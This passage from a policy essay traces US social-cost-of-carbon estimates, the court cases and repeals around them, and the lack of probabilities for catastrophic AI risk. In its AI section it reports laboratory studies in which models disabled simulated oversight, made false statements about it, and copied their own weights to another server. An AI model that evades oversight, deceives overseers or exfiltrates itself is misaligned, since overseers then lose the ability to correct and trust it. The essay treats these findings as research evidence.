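EPA used sets of FaIR parameters that scientists had prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report, rather than fitting an ECS curve. The scientists had started with a very large number of parameter combinations and kept 2,237 that were consistent with the observed climate and the IPCC's assessed ranges, including those for ECS and TCR. The ECS percentiles in EPA's runs are therefore close to those in the IPCC's 2021 column in the table above.

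This approach has two advantages over the 2010 curve. Each parameter set describes the whole climate, so a high ECS comes with values for ocean heat uptake and aerosol cooling that make it compatible with past warming. Climate scientists also did most of the translation from words to percentiles, which government officials had done in 2010. But someone still had to decide that "very likely" meant exactly 90 percent.

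Expert judgment has a larger role elsewhere in EPA's method. EPA used projections from Resources for the Future, a research institute, which had asked 10 specialists for the minimum, maximum and several percentiles of future emissions. The specialists also answered questions with known answers, and the institute gave more weight to those who did better. A separate panel of 10 economists did the same for economic growth. The institute combined the economists' answers with a statistical model, and nine of the economists gave a narrower range than the model's.

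EPA still averaged the results of its three damage modules, much as the working group had averaged those of DICE, FUND and PAGE.

Maureen Cropper, an economist who reviewed the draft, called it a "huge advance" and said it had adopted all of the National Academies' short-term recommendations, according to EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023). She had co-chaired the committee that wrote those recommendations, so she was a good judge of whether EPA followed them but not an independent judge of whether they were right.

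### Where the $190 came from

For a ton emitted in 2020, EPA's estimates were $120, $190 and $340 in 2020 dollars, at starting discount rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 percent. The middle value is almost four times the $51 it was meant to replace. The increase was already in EPA's 2022 draft, and a legal commentary on JD Supra attributed it largely to the lower discount rate and improved science.

Published values allow a rough split between the two. Both methods include a discount rate of 2.5 percent, at least at the start, so it can serve as a bridge:

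| Step | SCC for 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Working group's method at 3 percent | $51 | |
| Working group's method at 2.5 percent | $76 | $25 |
| EPA's method, starting at 2.5 percent | $120 | $44 |
| EPA's method, starting at 2 percent | $190 | $70 |

The two changes in the discount rate add $95, or about two-thirds of the total increase of $139. The rest comes from changes to climate, damage, projections, and risk aversion, and from letting the discount rate vary over time.

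How much of the increase comes from the new method and how much from the lower discount rate depends on which change is made first. *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (2022), by Rennert and colleagues, who built one of EPA's damage models, has results that allow the opposite order. It reports an SCC of $80 at a starting discount rate of 3 percent and $185 at 2 percent. Changing the method first raises the SCC by $29, from $51 to $80, and lowering the discount rate then adds $105, almost four-fifths of the total increase.

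Neither calculation separates climate from damage, but the 2010 DICE results give an idea of the effect of the new ECS range alone. A distribution with a median of 3 °C and 5th and 95th percentiles of 2 and 5 °C lowers the average SCC from $35.80 to about $33, and the 95th percentile from $71 to about $54. Better knowledge of ECS alone would therefore have slightly reduced the official SCC.

FaIR's faster initial warming has the opposite effect, raising the social cost of carbon by bringing damage forward to years that are discounted less. The published totals don't show which effect was larger. Even if the climate module, rather than the new damage estimates, accounted for the whole $44 step, it would explain less than a third of the increase.

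## Where did the political and legal disputes enter?

Presidents changed federal policy on the social cost of carbon in 2017, 2021 and 2025. The changes concerned whose damages to count, how heavily to discount them, and finally whether agencies should use a dollar value at all. None of them altered the ECS distribution.

| Decision | What changed | SCC for a ton emitted in 2020 | ECS distribution |
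|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 order | US damages only, at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent | About $7 and $1 | Same as in 2010 |
| January 2021 order | World damages again, at 2.5, 3 and 5 percent | $51 at 3 percent | Same as in 2010 |
| January 2025 order and budget office guidance | No value unless a law requires one | None in most rules | Not revised |

The ECS input changed only once, in EPA's 2023 estimates.

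### Counting only American damages

In March 2017, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 13783 disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents. Agencies could still put a value on carbon, but the order told them to follow OMB's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, on discount rates and on domestic versus international effects. Under the circular, analysts should focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States, report effects abroad separately, and use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The 7 percent rate represents the average return on private investment.

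EPA then recalculated the SCC with the same three models, five projections and ECS curve, but counted only the damage inside the United States. FUND and PAGE already calculated damage by region. For DICE, which did not, EPA assumed that the United States would suffer 10 percent of the world total.

Counting only US damages cut the SCC at a 3 percent discount rate by 86 percent, from about $50 a ton to about $7. Raising the discount rate to 7 percent cut the remainder by about the same proportion. No realistic change in climate sensitivity could have reduced the SCC this much. In the working group's DICE results, even an ECS of 1.5 °C, half the group's median, would reduce the SCC by less than two-thirds.

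Supporters of a domestic value argue that Americans pay for US regulations, and that the laws behind those regulations were passed for Americans' benefit. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues in its *Comment on the Proposed Repeal of GHG Standards* that an agency must weigh domestic costs against domestic benefits. Comparing global benefits with US costs can make a rule look worthwhile even when it costs Americans as a group more than it benefits them.

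The case for a global value is that countries end up worse off if each counts only its own losses. Suppose a ton of emissions does $50 of harm, split equally among ten identical countries. A country that counts only its own losses will pay no more than $5 to prevent that ton, although all ten would be better off if each paid up to $50. The working group used world damages in 2010 partly for this reason.

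The domestic share is also hard to estimate. The working group provisionally put it at 7 to 23 percent of the world total. In 2017 the National Academies pointed out that damage abroad can affect Americans through trade, migration and security, effects that the models mostly ignored.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 13990 reversed the policy in January 2021 and brought back the working group, which went back to counting global damages and using the old discount rates. These changes raised the estimate at a 3 percent discount rate roughly sevenfold without any new finding about the climate.

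### What the courts decided

Both opponents and supporters of the estimates went to court over them. Judges mostly asked whether an agency had the legal power to use a value and whether it had explained its choice.

**Zero Zone v. Department of Energy (2016).** Makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards in the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. They argued that the energy statute didn't let the department consider the SCC, and that the department had compared worldwide benefits with national costs. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the department could count effects abroad because saving energy at home causes them. It also noted that the manufacturers had not identified any foreign costs the department had missed. The court found that the department had adequately answered criticisms of the SCC estimates.

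In California v. Bernhardt (2020), a federal trial court in California threw out the Interior Department's repeal of most of a 2016 rule against methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. One reason was that the department had valued the extra methane with a US-only estimate developed after the 2017 order. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the order had withdrawn the working group's documents but did not "alter by fiat what constitutes the best available science."

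Three months later a federal judge in Wyoming threw out the original 2016 methane rule and faulted the department for justifying it with global climate benefits. The two decisions show that the choice between domestic and global values was unsettled even for a single program.

In *Louisiana v. Biden*, ten states challenged the restored values without waiting for a rule that used them. In February 2022 Judge James Cain, in Louisiana, barred the administration from using the values. He objected to their global scope and found that the president lacked the authority to impose such estimates. The Fifth Circuit suspended the order a month later and dismissed the case in 2023 because the states had shown no concrete injury from the estimates alone. Another appeals court had already rejected a similar Missouri-led suit for the same reason. Neither court ruled on whether the values were sound.

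These cases left agencies considerable freedom over modeling choices. The Seventh Circuit let the Department of Energy use world damages but didn't require other agencies to do so. In the California case, the court faulted the Interior Department for switching to a domestic value without justifying it scientifically. None of the courts chose an ECS distribution or a discount rate.

### From a low value to no value

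On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the working group again. The order went further than the 2017 one: it said the SCC suffered from "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science," and told EPA to consider eliminating it from federal permitting and regulatory decisions.

OMB followed in May 2025 with guidance that all agencies should put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly required it, and should then do no more than the statute demanded. OMB expected few such cases, if any. It justified the restriction largely by the uncertainty at each step from emissions to economic damage.

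The order also asked EPA to review its endangerment finding, the agency's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that motor vehicles contribute to the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the finding triggered EPA's legal duty to limit these emissions from vehicles. Repealing it would remove the need for a carbon value in vehicle rules, because there would be no standards to analyze.

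### The Energy Department's argument about climate sensitivity

ECS entered the dispute in July 2025, through a report that Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned from John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Curry and McKitrick had already argued for lower estimates of ECS or the SCC.

The report accepted the 4 °C upper end of the IPCC's 2021 "likely" range but argued for a lower end of about 1.8 °C instead of 2.5 °C, based on later work by Nicholas Lewis. Lewis had reanalyzed the evidence that Sherwood and colleagues combined in 2020 and found a median of about 2.2 °C instead of their 3.1 °C.

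The report argued that the SCC mostly reflects its assumptions, which can produce a high, low or even negative value, so it provides no independent evidence of how harmful emissions are. This is largely correct, and Pindyck had made a similar complaint. But the same criticism applies to any calculated total, including the compliance cost of a regulation. It is a reason to examine the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the damage is small.

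The report's preferred ECS would not make the damage small either. With the working group's DICE results at a 3 percent discount rate, Lewis's distribution gives an average SCC of about $21, about a third less than the $33 for the IPCC's 2021 range.

More than 85 scientists quickly responded with a joint review that accused the report of misrepresenting the literature. In September 2025 the National Academies concluded that the evidence behind the endangerment finding had grown stronger since 2009. *Comments on Endangerment Finding and Vehicle Standards* (2025), by the environmental policy group C2ES, objected that the report did not follow the government's own scientific standards.

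The economists' reply was more specific. The report had cited a study by Newell, Prest and Sexton for the claim that warming's net effect on economic output is probably positive. Resources for the Future (2025) pointed out that the study puts the chance of a negative effect at 92 percent. It also noted that the report left out the recent research that had led EPA to raise its SCC estimates. (Resources for the Future helped produce some of that research, so it had a stake in the argument, but the misreading of the study is easy to check.)

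The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how the report was produced. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to work in public, and the five authors had worked in private. The department dissolved the group in September 2025. In January 2026, Judge William Young in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law. The case was about the group's membership and secrecy, so it didn't settle whether the authors were right about ECS.

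### The vehicle repeal

EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles in February 2026. It had proposed a scientific argument as one of several grounds, but dropped it from the final rule. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) relies mainly on the arguments that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorize vehicle standards aimed at global climate change, and that such standards are futile because their effect on the climate is too small to matter.

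The futility argument needs a climate model, and EPA again used FaIR, with an uncertainty range for climate sensitivity based partly on the IPCC's. These are the results, with 95 percent ranges in parentheses:

| Scenario | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No exhaust emissions from any US road vehicle | 0.013 °C (0.009 to 0.017) | 0.037 °C (0.024 to 0.054) |
| Half of that reduction, as a rough stand-in for the standards | 0.007 °C (0.005 to 0.009) | 0.019 °C (0.012 to 0.027) |

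EPA compared these figures with the uncertainty in measuring the planet's average temperature in a given year, about 0.05 °C, and called the effect "de minimis," a legal term for something too trivial to count. (In one passage the rule gives 0.013 °C as the effect through 2100, which is really the figure for 2050. The correct figure, 0.037 °C, is still below 0.05 °C, though the top of its range is slightly above.)

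Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, of Harvard's environmental law program, object in *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) that this is still a scientific conclusion, although EPA says it dropped its scientific rationale. EPA replies that it used the models only to show that the standards would achieve little even if the models were right. That is a legitimate way to argue, but it means that the argument did not depend on uncertainty about ECS, because the effect is small at both ends of EPA's range.

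A temperature change too small to measure can still cause a large loss, because it affects the whole world economy. In EPA's baseline, the world is 2.66 °C warmer in 2100. If damage rises with the square of warming and 2.5 °C costs 2 percent of output, as in the earlier example for high temperatures, avoiding 0.019 °C of that warming would save about 0.03 percent of world output. Under the working group's projections for 2100, that is roughly $90 billion to $130 billion in that year alone. Discounted to today, it is about $10 billion to $14 billion at 3 percent, and less than $1 billion at 7 percent.

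Whether such an effect is legally trivial is a separate question. EPA estimates that the standards would avoid about 1 percent of the warming projected after 2027, and it cites decisions in which courts treated contributions of around 1 percent as negligible.

### No dollar value for 8.3 billion tons

EPA also published a cost-benefit analysis, as Clinton's 1993 order still requires, but said it didn't rely on the analysis to justify the repeal. In the analysis, EPA estimates that the repeal will add 8.3 billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions from 2027 to 2055, measured as carbon dioxide, but puts no dollar value on the climate damage from them. In the rule, EPA says only that there are costs and benefits it is "currently unable to fully quantify and monetize."

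The Congressional Research Service compared this with EPA's 2024 analyses of the same standards. The tons are almost identical, but their value is not:

| | 2024 standards | 2026 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions, 2027 to 2055 | 8.2 billion tons less | 8.3 billion tons more |
| Dollar value for climate damage | Yes | No |
| Dollar value for health effects of other pollutants | Yes | No |
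| Net benefit at a 3 percent discount rate | About $2.3 trillion | Between −$180 billion and $920 billion |

EPA thus found that adopting the standards was worth more than $2 trillion, and later that repealing them would probably also be beneficial. Some of the difference comes from real changes since 2024, such as the end of tax credits for electric cars. The two analyses also use dollars from slightly different years.

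The range for the repeal comes from four scenarios. In two of them, EPA counted only the first two and a half years of fuel savings from the standards, on the theory that buyers dislike the more efficient cars. EPA advertises savings of over $1.3 trillion, which is more than the net benefit in any of the four scenarios.

Multiplying 8.3 billion tons by past federal values per ton gives a rough estimate of the damage EPA left out. It would be about $1.6 trillion at the $190 that EPA adopted in 2023, about $420 billion at the $51 from 2021, and less than $60 billion at the domestic $7 from 2017. The highest figure would turn all four of EPA's scenarios into losses, while the lowest would hardly change them.

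### The power plant repeal

In September 2026 EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. The cost-benefit analysis for the 2025 proposal gave climate damage no dollar value either. E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* reported that the analysis focused overwhelmingly on the economic benefits of removing the standards, and described the omission as part of the administration's plan to discard the SCC. The omission was consistent with guidance from the month before the proposal, in which OMB told agencies to leave the value out.

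A carbon value may matter less to this decision than to the vehicle decision, because power plants also emit pollutants that harm health directly. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards for Power Plants* estimated that the proposed repeal would cost society $128.9 billion through 2050, counting only health effects and the power sector's finances. In November 2026, Resources for the Future estimated that the lost health benefits were more than double EPA's estimate of the savings.

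Along with the repeal, EPA proposed to find that it has no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from power plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued, according to *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026) on the group's website. The vehicle repeal also faces lawsuits, and 24 state attorneys general have asked EPA to reconsider it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. If the courts accept EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, the size of the SCC will no longer matter for these standards.

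### What a carbon value changes in one rule

Linn and McCormack recalculated the effects of repealing the standards for cars and light trucks in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026). They used a model of the vehicle market that lets manufacturers set prices, where EPA had assumed that companies pass on all their costs. These are the results for 2026 to 2050, discounted at 3 percent:

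| Effect of the repeal | Value |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' profits | +$864 billion |
| Consumers, after higher fuel costs | −$170 billion |
| Climate damage | −$1.4 trillion |
| Total | −$710 billion |

Without the climate damage, the repeal would be worth about $690 billion. Whether the repeal helps or harms society therefore depends on the carbon value, at least before counting the health effects of other pollutants, which Linn and McCormack left for later work.

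The next table uses their figures to compare the disputes described above. The calculation is rough, and it is not theirs. It assumes that a lower ECS would reduce their damage estimate by a third, as it does in the working group's DICE results, and that the US share of the damage is 14 percent, as in the 2017 values.

| Climate damage counted | Amount | Net effect of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| World damage | $1.4 trillion | −$710 billion |
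| World damage with a median ECS of about 2.2 °C | About $0.9 trillion | About −$200 billion |
| US damage only | About $0.2 trillion | About +$500 billion |
| None | $0 | About +$690 billion |

Accepting the Energy Department report's view of ECS would shrink the loss but not eliminate it. Counting only climate damage to the US would turn the loss into a gain, nearly as large as the gain from counting no climate damage.

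### Is an uncertain number worse than none?

Critics of the SCC have considerable evidence. Between 2017 and 2023, the government's values for the same ton of carbon dioxide ranged from $1 to $190. Estimates of the harm from the vehicle repeal also vary widely. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans’ Health and Well-Being* puts the climate harm from repealing all the vehicle standards at up to $4.2 trillion, three times Linn and McCormack's figure for cars and light trucks. Officials can use a number that varies this much to justify almost any rule they already favor. EPA makes a related argument about soot and smog, whose health effects it has also stopped valuing. It says its earlier point estimates gave the public a false sense of precision.

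Some critics go further and argue that the exact social cost of carbon doesn't matter. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2025) says compliance costs of hundreds of billions of dollars overwhelm "any plausible measure of benefits." But this claim depends on which values count as plausible, and it would be wrong at $190 a ton.

Opponents reply that leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as setting it to zero, because the total doesn't show that an item is missing. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way in 2007, and EDF makes the same argument about the 2026 repeal. According to Resources for the Future, EPA justified the omission by saying that the uncertainty would be much larger than the small change in temperature. Linn and McCormack answer that small effects from many policies add up, and that analysts should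 include the uncertainty in the calculation.

EPA kept another uncertain input, fuel prices, in its analysis even though nobody knows what gasoline will cost in 2050. It ran scenarios with different oil prices and published all the results. Critics could object that oil price forecasts can be checked against actual prices, while nobody will ever observe the damage from a single ton of carbon dioxide. That is a good reason to use a wider range for carbon than for oil, but it doesn't show that zero is the best value.

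Uncertainty is therefore a weak reason to leave climate damage out of a published total. The legal argument, that Congress never told EPA to weigh such damage when it regulates vehicles, doesn't depend on uncertainty.

Officials who distrust every estimate can instead calculate how large the damage would have to be to reverse the result, as Circular A-4 recommends for important effects that are hard to value. In Linn and McCormack's analysis, the repeal's costs and benefits are equal when climate damage is about half their estimate. Officials would then only have to judge whether the true damage is above or below that level.

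## What do AI risk panels say about likelihood, and would regulators use a number?

The US officials who estimated the social cost of carbon started from a temperature range that an expert panel had already called "likely." Two international panels now assess the evidence on AI for governments, but neither gives analysts a comparable estimate for the most severe risks.

### Who writes the assessments

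The older project is the International AI Safety Report, which governments started at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers AI systems that can do many kinds of tasks and the risks that arise as these systems become more capable. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people.

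Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations comment on a draft, as do companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The published list of nominating countries includes China and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The writers have full discretion over what to change, and the chair has ultimate responsibility. No government approves the wording, unlike that of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

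The second body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked the panel to synthesize existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and excluded military AI from its scope.

The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, but voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted no, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quoted a US representative as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes.

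The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The panel describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members," who serve in a personal capacity and don't have to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The next annual report is meant to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

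The two assessments involve some of the same people. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites that report for several of its statements about risk. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

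### How the panels word the risk of losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, and others find such outcomes implausible.

The UN panel's report does not define a likelihood scale. Bengio and colleagues do not give percentages for words such as "likely" in their summary or their discussion of loss of control. The table compares some of the two panels' phrases with the IPCC's scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 percent.

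| Phrase | Source | Nearest reading on the IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" | AI Safety Report | At least 66 percent, if the writers meant the IPCC's term |
| Loss of control has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" | AI Safety Report | None |
| Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | UN panel | None |
| The risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI agents gain autonomy | UN panel | None, because it gives a direction but no level |

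"Uncertain likelihood" could mean a probability of one in a million or one in two. "Grows significantly" could describe a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 10 to 20 percent. The UN wording would rank near the bottom of the scale in the IPCC's 2005 guidance, which ordered ways of describing uncertainty from the direction of change up to a full probability distribution.

"Plausible" is no more precise. Bengio and colleagues apply it to three paths for AI progress through 2030: a slowdown or plateau, continued progress at current rates, and dramatic acceleration. At most one of these can have a probability above 50 percent. They also present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An analyst who needed an average would have to choose weights for these scenarios, as the working group did when it weighted its five emissions projections equally.

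### Why a single figure is hard to agree on

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement about loss of control to three conditions:

- AI systems become capable of undermining human control.
- They have a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully.
- People deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so.

Laboratory tests provide some evidence on the first two. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. These tests show that models can do such things in situations researchers designed, but they don't measure how often models would do them in ordinary use.

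Differences of opinion about the three probabilities compound quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. The figures below are invented for illustration. Each probability assumes that the conditions before it have been met.

| | Capable | Harmful tendency | Opportunity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.08% |
| Middle view | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 50% | 90% | 40% |

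The pessimist's result is about 500 times the skeptic's, although they differ by a factor of less than five on two of the three conditions. Asking experts about each condition separately would at least show where they disagree, but the answers would be hard to combine because the conditions are linked. For example, companies may give more capable systems more access.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues judged, using evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become three to eight times longer in a year. A probability for "current systems" would need a date and probably a short expiry.

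The UN panel reports numbers when researchers have produced them. On AI's economic effects, it cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2 percent a year by 2030, rising to 1.9 or 2 percent if AI advances rapidly. The panel gives no comparable figure for loss of control.

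Even the productivity number is ambiguous. The panel describes the 1.2 percent as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote. An analyst who picked the wrong reading could credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway.

### What official impact analyses count

In the United States, Clinton's 1993 order gives agencies a reason to estimate the benefits of a major AI rule, including one meant to prevent a catastrophe. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report regularly on their training and safety tests. The department estimated the hours of paperwork, but not the damage from any disaster the reports might help prevent. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal four months later.

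State laws don't go through the White House review that Clinton's order set up. California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material," but the law sets no minimum probability for a material risk.

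In the impact assessment published with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated compliance costs of about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights mainly in words. Lawmakers added the Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" during later negotiations, so the 2021 cost figures don't cover them.

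In a 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, at first without new legal duties. The plan included no standard whose strictness could depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk.

None of these documents quantifies catastrophic AI risk. Regulators have instead relied on quantities that are easier to measure. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Choosing that threshold involves a judgment about risk, but not necessarily an explicit probability.

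The UN panel notes that leading AI developers also set their own risk thresholds, without standardized tests or outside verification, and restrict models that exceed them.

A court could change this, as the Ninth Circuit did for carbon in 2007, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would not apply to a regulator that sets AI rules without cost-benefit analysis.

### Calculations that already need a probability

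Economists have already begun weighing AI's benefits against its risks, ahead of regulators. In a 2024 paper, Stanford's Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), he found that the growth is worth the risk only if people's wellbeing keeps rising almost in proportion to the logarithm of their income, or if they also expect to live much longer.

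A simplified calculation, not Jones's own, shows why. Suppose a life is worth $10 million and has 40 years left. Each year is then worth $250,000, or about six times a yearly consumption of $40,000. If wellbeing is logarithmic in consumption, multiplying consumption by ten raises the value of a year from 6 to 8.3 (6 plus the natural logarithm of 10). A person would accept a one-time risk of death of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28 percent, for that increase.

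With a higher degree of risk aversion, the total gain from extra income has a ceiling:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk for 10 times the consumption | For 100 times the consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 28% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should develop transformative AI only if the one-time risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent, assuming a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and economic growth of 30 percent a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) That limit is less than a sixtieth of the one in the table for the same risk aversion. Both calculations assume enormous economic gains, so most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how bad extinction would be. People who agree on the probability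 of extinction could therefore still disagree about the policy.

In a second paper, published in 2025, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person (about $86,000). Jones also drew a comparison with the response to Covid-19, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He concluded that spending at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing AI risk could be justified, even without counting future generations.

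Neither spending estimate uses a panel's probability, because none was available. Jones relied on the view of many experts that the risk over the next decade is at least as large as that of Covid-19. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a 1 percent figure to represent the low estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is skeptical of such risks, and finds that society should still be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption each year to avoid them. Using a skeptic's figure is a sensible test of the conclusion, but one person's public estimate is a weak basis for a budget.

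### Where the available numbers come from

The largest survey on the question is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, about 15 percent. Economists still draw on this literature. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), for example, cites the survey and both of Jones's papers.

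Grace and colleagues asked different groups of respondents about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," with three versions of the question:

| Cause of the outcome | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |

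The second version describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Respondents may have found the risk easier to imagine when the question spelled out a cause. An official who used the survey would have to choose a wording and also choose between the median and the mean. For two of the versions, the mean is about three times the median.

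The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, used a different approach in 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks, who made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers over several months. These were their median probabilities for events caused by AI before 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
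|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimates are six to eight times as high as the superforecasters', and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters have a better record on ordinary political and economic questions, which is a reason to trust them more. But both groups thought it unlikely that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it lower odds than the experts did. AI did so that year, which the UN panel notes was significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

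AI experts may also have chosen the field because they worry about AI. Both projects collected their answers before most of the recent progress in AI, so those answers may no longer reflect what the respondents believe.

Applying Jones's $10 million per life to these estimates shows how much the choice of source matters. The rough calculation below is not his, and it assumes that 20 years of spending would eliminate the whole risk.

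| Source of the probability of extinction | Probability | Value per person | Share of US output each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $38,000 | 2% |
| AI experts in the same forecasting project | 3% | $300,000 | 17% |
| Surveyed researchers, median | 5% | $500,000 | 29% |
| Surveyed researchers, mean | 16% | $1.6 million | 93% |

(The surveyed researchers' answers also include permanent disempowerment.)

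The last row can't be a real budget, because economists estimate the value of a life from how people respond to small risks, such as those of a dangerous job, and the method doesn't work for large ones. The more realistic rows depend on how much of the risk the spending removes. If it removed only a tenth, the superforecasters' estimate would justify spending 0.2 percent of output a year, which is below Jones's 1 percent, and the researchers' median would justify about 3 percent, which is above it.

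No survey described here measures how much a particular rule would lower the risk, which a regulator would need to know. An agency could follow Circular A-4 and work backward from the cost. Suppose a testing requirement costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the rule's benefits would equal its cost if it lowered the annual probability by one in 10,000. Officials would then have to decide whether the tests would lower the probability by that much.

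## Which lessons carry over to an AI risk panel, and which do not?

The carbon case suggests four lessons for a panel on AI risk. Each faces an objection, often from the same history.

### If a panel publishes words, its readers choose the numbers

US officials read the IPCC's "likely" as a probability of exactly two-thirds, and Socolow read the same sentence as a one-in-six chance of an ECS above 4.5 °C, but the IPCC had chosen neither figure. If an AI panel calls a catastrophe "unlikely," an economist who needs an average will also have to choose a probability, probably knowing less about the evidence than the panel does.

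The volume on impacts in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes a similar argument over future emissions. Stephen Schneider and others wanted experts to assign the probabilities, arguing that decision-makers would otherwise do it themselves without the techniques that control known biases in such judgments. Their opponents replied that under "deep uncertainty," when experts disagree even about which model is right, the resulting probabilities may misrepresent what anyone knows. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), Grubler and Nakicenovic argued that scientists should research all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

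The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar case about AI and adds a political argument. It says a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its example is restricting the release of open AI models, which would leave people who benefit from those models worse off. The essay does not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

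This is a better argument against basing a restriction on a weak number than against publishing it. Even if a panel publishes no number, others will be used in the debate, since economists have already based calculations on surveys and on one researcher's public estimate. But the lesson only matters where somebody needs an average, and AI regulators have mostly not needed one.

### The choice matters most where the panel said nothing

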